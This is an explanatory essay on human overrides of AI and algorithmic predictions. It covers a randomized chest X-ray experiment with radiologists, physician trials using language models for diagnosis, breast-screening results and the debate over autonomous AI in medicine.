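Researchers could not observe how defendants detained by the bail judges would have behaved if released, and could not control what each judge knew. Agarwal and colleagues avoided both problems with an experiment. They had professional radiologists read old chest X-rays, randomly varied what the radiologists saw, and asked a panel of specialists to judge every case. Some readings came with predictions from a model more accurate than most of the radiologists. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy.

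### The experiment

The 227 radiologists read X-rays drawn from 324 patient records in Stanford University's health system. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for hospitals. The radiologists saw each X-ray by itself, with the patient's clinical history, with the model's predictions, or with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

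The model, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays to estimate the probability of each of several findings. It used only the image, so the clinical history was private information that only the radiologists could use. That history can change a diagnosis. A cloudy patch on a lung may be fluid, pus or blood, and pneumonia is a more likely cause if the patient has a persistent cough, whereas cancer is more likely if there is no cough.

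For each finding, the radiologists gave the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central part of the chest.

Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment in three versions. In the largest, 159 radiologists each read X-rays from 15 patients under each condition and never saw the same patient twice. In another, 33 radiologists in Vietnam each read X-rays from the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget earlier predictions. The remaining 35 radiologists each read X-rays from 50 patients without the predictions and then again with them. The repeated readings show how each radiologist's opinion of the same patient changed.

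Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, who read every X-ray along with the patient's history. The researchers averaged the five radiologists' probabilities for each finding and counted it as present if the average was above 50%. They used a panel rather than hospital records because most chest conditions have no definitive test and doctors order further tests mainly when they already suspect something, which creates a selective-labels problem in the records.

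### Accuracy with and without the predictions

The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a finding and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the right patient 85% of the time. A formula that combined its prediction with a radiologist's unaided estimate did so 88% of the time and was more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the model lacked, and the two together could outperform either alone.

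The table shows the results when the radiologists did the combining themselves. The first row is the average gap between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, which counts as 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent.

| Average | X-ray alone | Change with clinical history | Change with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from the panel's verdict | 0.226 | −0.009 | +0.003 |
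| Gap from the model's prediction | 0.212 | −0.001 | −0.040 |
| Reading time | 154 seconds | +8 seconds | +6 seconds |

Seeing the clinical history reduced the gap between the radiologists' assessments and the panel's by 4%, a statistically significant improvement. Seeing the model's predictions made no detectable difference to the gap, although the radiologists clearly used them, since their probabilities moved almost a fifth of the way towards the model's. People judging hotel reviews became more accurate when they saw an AI's answers, but these radiologists on average did not.

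The average combines gains and losses. Seeing the prediction helped radiologists when the model put the probability of a finding near zero, and hurt them when it put the probability in the middle of the range. Too few predictions were above 80% to say much about those cases. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that the finding was absent.

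The way the researchers measured accuracy probably exaggerates the harm from uncertain predictions. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of having a finding. A radiologist who reports 5% will differ from the eventual verdict by 0.23 on average, while one who reports the correct 20% will differ by 0.32. A prediction that moved her from 5% to 20% would therefore make her appear less accurate.

The radiologists' follow-up decisions also agreed with the panel less often when the model was uncertain, but this measure has a similar flaw. The typical radiologist treated a missed finding as about twice as bad as a false alarm, which justifies follow-up whenever the chance of a finding is above one in three. Many of these follow-ups count as errors even though they were sensible. The radiologists' decisions matched the panel's 73% of the time, while someone who never recommended follow-up would have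 matched it about 85% of the time, because only about 15% of the findings were present. Still, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that someone who combined the evidence correctly would have improved on the same measure of the gap, even when the model was uncertain, so the measure probably doesn't explain the whole result.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data using 15 findings and counting each reading as simply right or wrong. Average accuracy was slightly higher with the predictions (90.61%) than without them (90.09%). Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched how often they were right gained more from the predictions. This is plausible, because a radiologist who knows how often she is wrong can better judge when to rely on the predictions. Experience seems to matter less. According to Healthcare in Europe's *How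 AI both helps and hurts radiologist performance*, an analysis of 140 of these radiologists found that none of years of practice, specialising in chest radiology or previous use of AI tools reliably predicted who would benefit.

### How the radiologists combined the evidence

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who updates their beliefs correctly. The comparison is easiest in odds, where a 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4. Let *O* be the odds of a finding after the radiologist has read the X-ray. Let *R* be the strength of the model's evidence, meaning how many times likelier its prediction is if the finding is present than if it is absent. The correct new odds are *R* × *O*. The researchers allowed radiologists to give each part too much or too little weight:

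log(reported odds) = *b* · log *R* + *d* · log *O*

A radiologist who updates correctly has *b* = *d* = 1. She shows automation neglect if *b* is smaller than *d* and automation bias if *b* is larger. Agarwal and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the model's evidence far too little weight relative to their own.

For example, suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, and the model's prediction is ten times more likely if the finding is present than if it is absent. Her odds should rise from 1:4 to 10:4, which is a probability of 71%. With the estimated weights, she would report only about 35%.

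Automation neglect alone can't explain why the predictions did harm. A radiologist who gave her own reading full weight and the model's evidence too little would still adjust her assessment in the right direction, and never too far. If the prediction changed her decision, the new decision would be the one that the combined evidence supported.

The second mistake is about the size of *R*. The radiologist and the model look at the same image, so her own odds already include much of the model's evidence. She should count only what the prediction adds for patients whose X-rays look like this one to her. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists behaved as if the prediction were independent of their own reading, an error the researchers call "signal dependence neglect".

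Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as common in patients with the finding as in those without it, which raises her odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The model also predicts 40%, based entirely on the same shadow. If she had not examined the patient, she would be right to multiply the starting odds by six because of the prediction. But if she multiplies her updated odds by six again, she gets 36 to 9, or 80%. The probability should still be 40%, because she has already counted the shadow.

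She can also move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the model detects both the shadow and a detail she missed, which is half as common in patients with the finding as in patients without it. The model then predicts 25%, or odds of 3 to 9. The detail should halve her odds, lowering her estimate from 40% to 25%. But the model's odds are three times the odds for all patients, which are 1 to 9, or 10%. If she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she will triple her odds to 18 to 9, or 67%.

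Automation neglect partly offsets this mistake. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would report about 48% instead of 67%. Training radiologists only to trust the model more could therefore make them less accurate in cases like this one. They would also need to learn how much of the model's evidence they had already seen.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this explanation by estimating two updates for each case: the update that the prediction warranted given the radiologist's own reading, and the update she would make if she treated the prediction as independent of that reading. They then grouped the cases by how the two updates compared. Negative numbers in the table mean that seeing the prediction brought radiologists' assessments closer to the panel's.

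| Update if the prediction is treated as independent | Share of cases | Observed change in gap | Estimated change with correct updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than warranted | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, larger than warranted | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The radiologists improved only in the first group. The gains and losses almost cancel out when weighted by group size, which matches the lack of an average effect. If the radiologists had updated correctly, the average gap would have shrunk by about 0.08, or roughly a third.

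The evidence for double counting is fairly strong, because the explanation predicts which cases should get worse as well as how much radiologists should respond overall. It also fitted the reported probabilities better than two alternatives in which radiologists allowed for the overlap. However, the researchers did not register this part of the analysis in advance, and the correct update is itself an estimate from a machine-learning model. They also considered whether fear of liability made radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower it. Such fear can't explain why radiologists improved when the model's probability was near zero, because on average they lowered their estimates in those cases.

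### Dividing cases between radiologists and the model

If people combine the evidence badly, a hospital could avoid asking them to. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best rule for assigning each case to the model alone, an unaided radiologist, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. The rule uses only the model's prediction for the case. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and a prediction costs nothing, and varied the cost of missing a finding.

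For airspace opacity, the model should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than about $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take more of the cases, up to 51%, and read most of those without seeing the prediction. The most accurate way of dividing cases between the model and radiologists reduced the harm from errors and saved $4.90 per patient, compared with having an unaided radiologist read every case.

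Radiologists who see the model's prediction get few cases because either the model alone or an unaided radiologist usually does better. When the model is confident that a finding is absent, its prediction helps radiologists, but the model alone is more accurate still. When it is uncertain, unaided radiologists are more accurate than either the model or radiologists who have seen its prediction. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the predictions. If they combined the predictions with their own evidence correctly, the model alone would decide only 21% of cases and radiologists who had seen the prediction would read the rest, even if a missed finding cost $10,000.

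This arrangement removes most overrides because nobody reviews the confident predictions, and radiologists read the uncertain cases without a prediction to overrule. It could fail badly if the model were confidently wrong about some unusual kind of patient, as the Go program KataGo was about rings of stones, because no radiologist would read those patients' X-rays.

The savings may also be smaller in practice. The analysis treats one finding at a time, but a chest X-ray can show many. If the model is confident that there is no airspace opacity but uncertain about the heart, a radiologist still has to look at the image. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew that only difficult cases reached them. The right division of cases between the model and radiologists also depends on how busy the radiologists are. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*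 (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that also chooses what to show the person, and that can adapt to a change in the value placed on human time without retraining. In three tests, one using records of radiologists working with AI, the method matched or outperformed the policies it was compared with.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported that Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's designers, and the physician Eric Topol had called for a clear division of work between AI and radiologists.

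A hospital could also have the radiologist read the X-ray without seeing the prediction, then use a formula to combine the two. The formula that put the right patient first 88% of the time worked this way. This method uses the radiologist's private information, and she doesn't have to work out how much of the model's evidence she has already counted. But Agarwal and colleagues note that radiologists might change what they report if they knew a machine would adjust it.

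### The panel, the model and the setting

The model's advantage depends partly on using a panel of five specialists as the standard, and they can be wrong even when they agree. When Agarwal and colleagues instead used the other participants' unaided readings as the standard, the model's rank fell from the 78th percentile to between the 43rd and the 48th, depending on whether those participants had seen the patient's history. By that standard, the model was about as good as a typical radiologist in the experiment. The participants outnumbered the panel but had less expertise, and any mistakes they shared became part of the standard, which may make them look more accurate than they were.

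The effect of the predictions also varied somewhat with the standard used to measure accuracy. The predictions made radiologists slightly more accurate when their assessments were compared with the panel's average probability instead of its yes-or-no verdict, but less accurate when the comparison was with participants who had seen only the X-ray. The predictions had no large average benefit under any of these standards.

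The result for clinical history has a related weakness. The panel had read the history, so radiologists who also read it might have agreed with the panel more often partly for that reason. The history no longer helped when the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray. But that standard seems no more reliable, because it leaves out facts that doctors use to diagnose.

CheXpert dates from 2019 and uses only images. Radiologists would find it harder to improve on a more accurate model, or on one that also used the doctor's notes. But radiologists who had used one tool for years, and learned how their cases turned out, might combine its predictions with their own judgement better than these participants did.

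The cases were also historical, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. This probably did not make the radiologists careless. They were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally diagnosed the patients, and offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference.

### AI in hospitals and breast screening

Radiologists seem to overrule a model less often over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a tool that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of its flags, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the flags were usually right or stopped checking them carefully, so the trend doesn't show whether accuracy rose. Patient mortality did not change.

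Sometimes the radiologists diagnosed a clot that the tool had not flagged. In 54% of the follow-up scans after such overrides, the radiologist and the tool agreed within 30 days that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably false alarms, but in other patients treatment may have cleared a real clot. Doctors also choose whom to scan again, so the 54% figure may not apply to all such overrides.

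MASAI, a large breast-screening trial, gave more encouraging results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or Sweden's usual practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

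The ASCO Post reports that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers without increasing the rate of false positives, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings. HealthDay (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse on this measure, and it did.

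MASAI had no group screened by the AI alone. It therefore shows that screening with the AI improved on screening without it, but not whether the radiologists improved on the AI's own verdicts. It also tested several changes at once, because the AI determined how many people read each mammogram as well as marking suspicious areas. Having more people read high-risk mammograms could help even if the radiologists were no better at combining the AI's marks with their own judgement than those in the chest X-ray experiment were at using its predictions.

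To measure the overrides, researchers would need to set a score above which the AI alone would recall a woman for further tests, and then compare its decision with the radiologists' in every case. If the AI would have recalled a woman and the radiologists did not, a cancer that appeared before her next screening would suggest that they were wrong to overrule it. Researchers would also need to count the cancers that the radiologists found in women who scored below the threshold, and the healthy women above it whom they spared further tests.

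## Physicians diagnosing with a language model

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw a prediction without having to ask for it. A doctor who consults a chatbot has to describe the patient and ask a question, so the advice depends partly on how she does this. If she does worse than the chatbot would have done alone, she may have overruled good advice or never received it.

### The 2024 trial

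This ambiguity makes the best-known trial hard to interpret. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their normal references, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. A randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4 through the paid version of ChatGPT. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one, and suggested up to three next steps. The graders didn't know which group each answer came from.

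Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers entered the same cases into GPT-4 themselves, its median score was 92%. After statistical adjustment, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The true gap could plausibly be from 2 to 30 points, partly because the model's result came from only three runs through six cases.

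A physician with access to GPT-4 could score lower than the model alone for several reasons. She might ask a narrow question, such as what causes a particular symptom, and never get a diagnosis. She might describe the case badly and get a worse answer than the researchers did. She might also get the right answer and reject it, and only this would be an override. Even if she agreed with the model, she could score lower by writing less, because many of the points were for listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them.

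The trial doesn't show how much each of these contributed. The researchers had refined their prompt before they tested the model alone, whereas the physicians had no training in writing prompts and could use the model as much or as little as they liked. More than half of those with access had previously used a language model less than once a month. All 22 whose chat records survived used GPT-4 during the trial, but the researchers reported no comparison of each physician's answers with the model's advice, so we can't tell how often physicians overruled it. Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting may explain the gap, and that hospitals could train physicians to write prompts or build good prompts into their software.

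### Trials in which physicians gained more

Physicians with little training in using a language model can still benefit from it. Goh, Gallo, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested 92 physicians on how to manage patients, such as what to do about a spot on the lung found by accident on a scan. The physicians received only basic instruction in using GPT-4. They averaged 43.0% with it and 35.7% without it, while the model alone averaged 43.7%. These scores look low because the marking scheme gave credit for every reasonable answer, and nobody would be expected to think of them all.

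But physicians could benefit in this trial without judging the model's advice well. The graders gave points for good answers and took none away for bad ones, so a physician could add the model's suggestions to her own without lowering her score. Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case, and longer answers tended to score higher. Adjusting for length reduced the estimated benefit from 6.5 points to 3.7. A reviewer who rated the answers for potential harm found similar rates of severe harm with the model (7.7%) and without it (7.5%). The earlier trial was stricter in one respect, because physicians could list only three diagnoses and had to choose one.

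Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether prompting was the problem in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They used the same vignettes and marking scheme as the 2024 trial, but wrote the instructions to GPT-4 themselves, so the 70 physicians only had to paste in the case. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis before forming their own. The others wrote down their answers first, then pasted them in with the case and decided whether to revise them. The researchers also designed the system to set out where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, and to critique each diagnosis.

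Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who first answered without it scored 75%, then 82% after seeing it. The AI alone averaged 87%, though the paper's abstract gives 90%, apparently the median. The gap of 2 to 5 points between the AI and the physicians who had seen its analysis was not statistically significant, but the AI's score came from only 30 answers, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

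Everett and colleagues credit the redesigned workflow for the improvement over the 2024 result. This is plausible because the physicians' unaided scores and the AI's own score were about the same in both trials. However, 39% of their participants already used generative AI every week, compared with 12% of the physicians who had GPT-4 in the earlier trial. The second group could also reconsider their answers, and no comparison group did so without the AI.

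Physicians who changed an answer after seeing the AI's analysis usually improved it. The final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient, made up only four of the 19 available points. In the group that saw the AI second, scores on these four points rose in 52 cases, by a total of 102 points, and fell in 12, by a total of 13. These results don't show how often physicians were right when they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answers.

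A trial in Pakistan produced a much larger gain. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes 58 physicians, all trained to use language models. Those with access to a model scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. Because both groups had the training, the trial doesn't show how much the training helped.

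The last column of the table shows how much of the AI's lead over unaided physicians disappeared when physicians could use the AI. Scores are medians in the first row and averages in the others.

| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% | About 10% |
| Patient management, 2025 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | About 90% |
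| Trained physicians in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | About 83% | About 70% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | About 80% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | About 60% |

None of these trials found synergy. But physicians closed such different shares of the model's lead that the 2024 gap can't be a constant effect of involving a physician. Physicians did far better on the same vignettes when the researchers wrote the model's instructions, so much of the gap probably arose because physicians never obtained the good advice the model could give. Bad overrides may still explain part of it, because Everett and colleagues' system criticised the physicians' own diagnoses, which could have kept some of them from rejecting a correct answer.

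The order in which physicians saw the analysis may also have affected how readily they followed it. Those who saw it first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. Following the AI more closely would help when the AI is usually right, but would also make its errors more dangerous.

### Planted errors

Qazi and colleagues tested this danger by giving some physicians bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes their 2025 trial, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All of the physicians had completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. About 70%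 of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to the research digest NEJM Clinician.

The physicians who received flawed advice scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. They ranked the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others, and the gap was 18.3 points after adjustment. These averages understate the effect of a bad recommendation, because the advice was sound in half of the vignettes. If both groups did equally well when the advice was sound, the physicians who got flawed advice were right on only 62% of the vignettes where it was flawed, or 54% using the adjusted gap.

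We can use these figures to estimate roughly when such physicians would improve on a model. When the advice was wrong, they reached the right diagnosis about 58% of the time (*s* in the break-even formula). When it was right, physicians in the other group reached a wrong diagnosis 9.5% of the time (*f*). The ratio *s*/*f* is about 6, so physicians with these rates would match a model that is right about 86% of the time. They would improve on a less accurate model and do worse than a more accurate one.

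Suppose the model is right in 700 of 1,000 cases. Physicians with these rates would correct 174 of its 300 errors and change about 67 of its right answers to wrong ones, raising the number correct to about 807. If the model were right in 950 cases, they would correct 29 errors but change about 90 right answers to wrong ones, leaving about 889 correct. These estimates assume that every sound recommendation ranked the right diagnosis first, and they include physicians who never looked at the advice. Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the mistakes a model makes on its own.

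The same physicians could therefore look too trusting with one model and too sceptical with another. Both problems come from poor discrimination, meaning that physicians can't reliably tell the model's wrong answers from its right ones. To fix this, they need reasons to doubt particular answers. A general warning about the model's errors would lead those who heeded it to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

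*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training could consult six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The researchers produced these ratings by averaging the scores of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

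This is encouraging, because a warning tied to a particular case can lead a physician to reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. But the reported gain is for the benchmark figure and the traffic lights together, so we can't tell which helped. It also combines results for flawed and sound recommendations, and physicians may have lost some accuracy on sound advice that received a poor rating.

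The improvement in discrimination came at least partly from the three models. If they can identify bad recommendations, a hospital could have software correct or withhold those recommendations before a physician sees them. Testing whether the physician adds anything would require a group in which the software made the final decision. The traffic lights would also be least useful for mistakes that all the models share, and planting errors in one model's answers would probably not reproduce those mistakes.

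### The dispute over AI without physicians

In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue against relying on physicians to catch AI errors. They argue that language models already rival or outperform physicians at gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They also argue that when AI alone consistently beats people alone, it beats the combination too, and conclude that a physician who checks the AI's work is likely to make it worse. They expect the gap to widen as models improve and physicians who rely on them lose their skills, and think autonomous AI could be ready for some medical work by 2030.

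Much of their evidence compares AI alone with physicians alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes several of the studies they cite. In one, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. As with Meehl's formulas, such comparisons can show that the AI is more accurate than physicians, but not that physicians reduce accuracy when they override it.

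The essay bases its claim about combinations partly on Vaccaro and colleagues' review, in which adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was the better of the two. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found physicians with AI did no better than AI alone and, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the 16-point gap between GPT-4 and the physicians who used it in the 2024 trial. That gap is weak support for a general rule, since the redesigned workflow reduced it to between 2 and 5 points on the same vignettes. Still, none of the trials described above showed synergy that critics of the essay could cite.

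The essay makes an exception for radiology, where its authors think people and AI work best together because AI alone hasn't reliably beaten physicians. They also acknowledge studies in which physicians matched or beat the AI, including some on patients with unusual symptoms.

Nearly all of the evidence comes from vignettes and simulated patients, as the essay acknowledges, which probably makes overrides look less useful than they are in practice. In a vignette, someone has already examined the patient, decided what matters and written it down, so the physician and the model read the same text. In person, the physician may notice that a patient is confused or is hiding how much he drinks, and knowing something the model doesn't could justify overruling it. Goh and colleagues warned against treating their result as support for diagnosis without physician oversight, partly because the trial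 didn't test interviewing patients or collecting data.

Everett and colleagues point out that vignettes may also overstate the model's performance, because its training data often include cases written in a similar style. But physicians in a trial may be more careful than they would be at the end of a busy clinic. A 2023 randomised trial provides some stronger evidence. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with help from a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The trial involved real patients, but it compared the AI with physicians, so it doesn't show whether a physician who could overrule the AI would have improved the result.

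Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in the kind of care it predicts. Medical Economics reports that Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and that Vinod Khosla is an investor in both Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to check how they chose their evidence, though it doesn't make their argument wrong. epocrates notes that they dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT, yet GPT-4 and o3 are also out of date. The different treatment is partly defensible, because if an old model already beat physicians at a task, a newer one probably will too, whereas an old model's failure is weak evidence about its successors.

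The American Medical Association, which represents physicians and so has a stake in the outcome, takes the opposite position. A framework it published that August keeps physicians central to patient care. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine. He also doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room.

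Other physicians have been divided over the essay. Vinay Prasad wrote that its central claim could well be true and that he was surprised anyone would disagree, though he noted how angry many doctors were about it. Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, thinks medicine's experience with quality improvement is a reason for caution. Researchers in that field traditionally distinguish how well clinicians follow good procedures from how patients fare. A high score on a vignette is evidence about how well procedures are followed, but it doesn't establish how patients fare. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that refusing to accept AI's growing role delays decisions about how to use it and pay for it.

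Whyte's position is partly compatible with the essay's. A hospital could let an AI make diagnoses while doctors examined patients, comforted them and helped them choose between treatments. The two sides disagree about who should have the final say when the doctor and the AI reach different diagnoses. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey by Sermo, a network for physicians, in which 99% of respondents said that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. None thought AI should manage routine clinical decisions without oversight. These answers are not evidence that physicians' overrides are accurate.

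The law gives physicians another reason to want the final say. Liability rules generally treat them as exercising independent judgement when they use AI, so a physician may be blamed for a bad recommendation she had no good reason to doubt. The US Food and Drug Administration has begun to consider other arrangements. According to Axios, it issued a discussion paper in August 2026 about assessing medical devices that use generative AI much as physicians are assessed. Testing the AI alone could show whether it is competent to diagnose, but the agency would also have to test it with a supervising physician to learn whether the physician makes its diagnoses more accurate.

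## What the cases share and where they differ

The results from medicine, courts, business and chess are hard to compare because researchers have measured overrides in such different ways. For each of the main cases, the table shows whether the human or the algorithm was more accurate alone, whether anyone isolated the effect of the overrides, and what counted as the right answer.

| Case | More accurate alone | Overrides isolated? | How researchers fixed the truth | Result |
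|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians shown a formula for brain damage | Formula | Partly, on 24 records | Known diagnosis | Below the formula, perhaps by chance |
| Planners editing sales forecasts | Not tested | Yes, edit by edit | Actual sales | Cuts usually helped, increases often hurt |
| Merchants overruling a stocking tool | Not tested | Yes, by experiment | Profit | Profit fell 5.77%, but rose on new products |
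| Merchants editing an algorithm's forecasts | Not tested | Yes, by experiment | Profit | Profit rose 4.92% |
| Recruiters hiring against a job test | Not tested | Indirectly, from exception rates | How long people stayed | More exceptions went with shorter stays |
| Freestyle chess teams, 2005–08 | Engines | No | An engine's rating of the moves | Teams were probably somewhat stronger |
| Bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city | Not tested | Yes, by estimation | Misconduct, estimated for people in jail | Misconduct rose, though 10% of judges improved on the algorithm |
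| Bail judge in Wisconsin | Judge, if all errors count equally | No | Misconduct, with limits for missing outcomes | Seeing the tool made no detectable difference |
| Child-welfare call workers | Not tested | Only for a faulty score | The corrected score | Workers caught many scores that were too low |
| Radiologists reading chest X-rays | Model, against 78% of them | Partly | Five specialists' opinion | Predictions brought no average gain |
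| Physicians using language models | Model | Mostly not | Marking schemes for written cases | At or below the model alone |

In six of the eleven rows, nobody measured how well people would have done without the algorithm. Most of these studies used workplace records or trials, which can show whether overrides helped but not whether people who predict badly also override badly. Most of the studies that did measure people alone didn't isolate their overrides.

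Overrides helped most clearly when people knew something specific that the algorithm did not, such as what a manufacturer had said about demand for a new part. In several other cases, people had extra information but misjudged how much it mattered, as the weaker bail judges did with missing telephone numbers. So good overrides in these fields may require private information, but having it is not enough.

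### Experiments that measured all three conditions

The 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed date from January 2020 to June 2023 and gave 370 separate comparisons. The experiments measured performance in different units, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation

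The standard deviation measures how much scores vary within the groups, and *J*, which is slightly below 1, corrects for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the combination scored about 2.3 points lower than the baseline. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.23 also puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the baseline's scores.

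| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

The last two rows are the most useful for understanding overrides. People working with an AI did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate, and better than people alone when people were more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. The experiments on fake hotel reviews and bird images fit this explanation. Both had the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy, but people were worse than the AI at judging the reviews and better at classifying the birds. Their overrides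 lowered accuracy on the reviews and raised it from 73% to 90% on the birds, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors the AI made per 100 images.

I think the pattern also depends on who makes the final decision, and humans made it in more than 95% of the systems. A person who performs better than the AI can maintain that performance by ignoring it, but a person who performs worse can match the AI only by accepting all its answers, including those that look wrong to them. To separate the effect of who decides from the effect of differences in skill, researchers would need many more experiments in which the AI makes the final decision.

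The average of −0.23 is also a poor guide to any particular case. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error. About 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and these had an average effect of −0.27. The average was +0.19 for tasks such as writing or making images, but this could be chance because there were only 34 comparisons. The baseline is the score of whichever party did better in the experiment, so luck will sometimes inflate it and make the combination look slightly worse than it was.

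The review also did not measure overrides separately. The gap between the human-AI combination and the AI alone gives only their net effect. The same net loss could come from someone who rarely overrides the AI but is usually wrong when they do, or from someone who overrides it constantly and falls just short of the break-even ratio. The first person needs better reasons for overriding, while the second might improve just by making fewer of their weakest overrides.

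In the review, neither explaining the system's answers nor showing its confidence level made a significant difference, although many designers hope these features will help people override more wisely.

### Newer systems

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that the review found no overall effect among studies from 2022–23. This could be a sign that the losses were disappearing as systems improved or as researchers learned to design better experiments.

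A much larger update makes that less likely. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reviewed experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the original review. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). But only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so most of this newer research can't show whether people improved on the AI.

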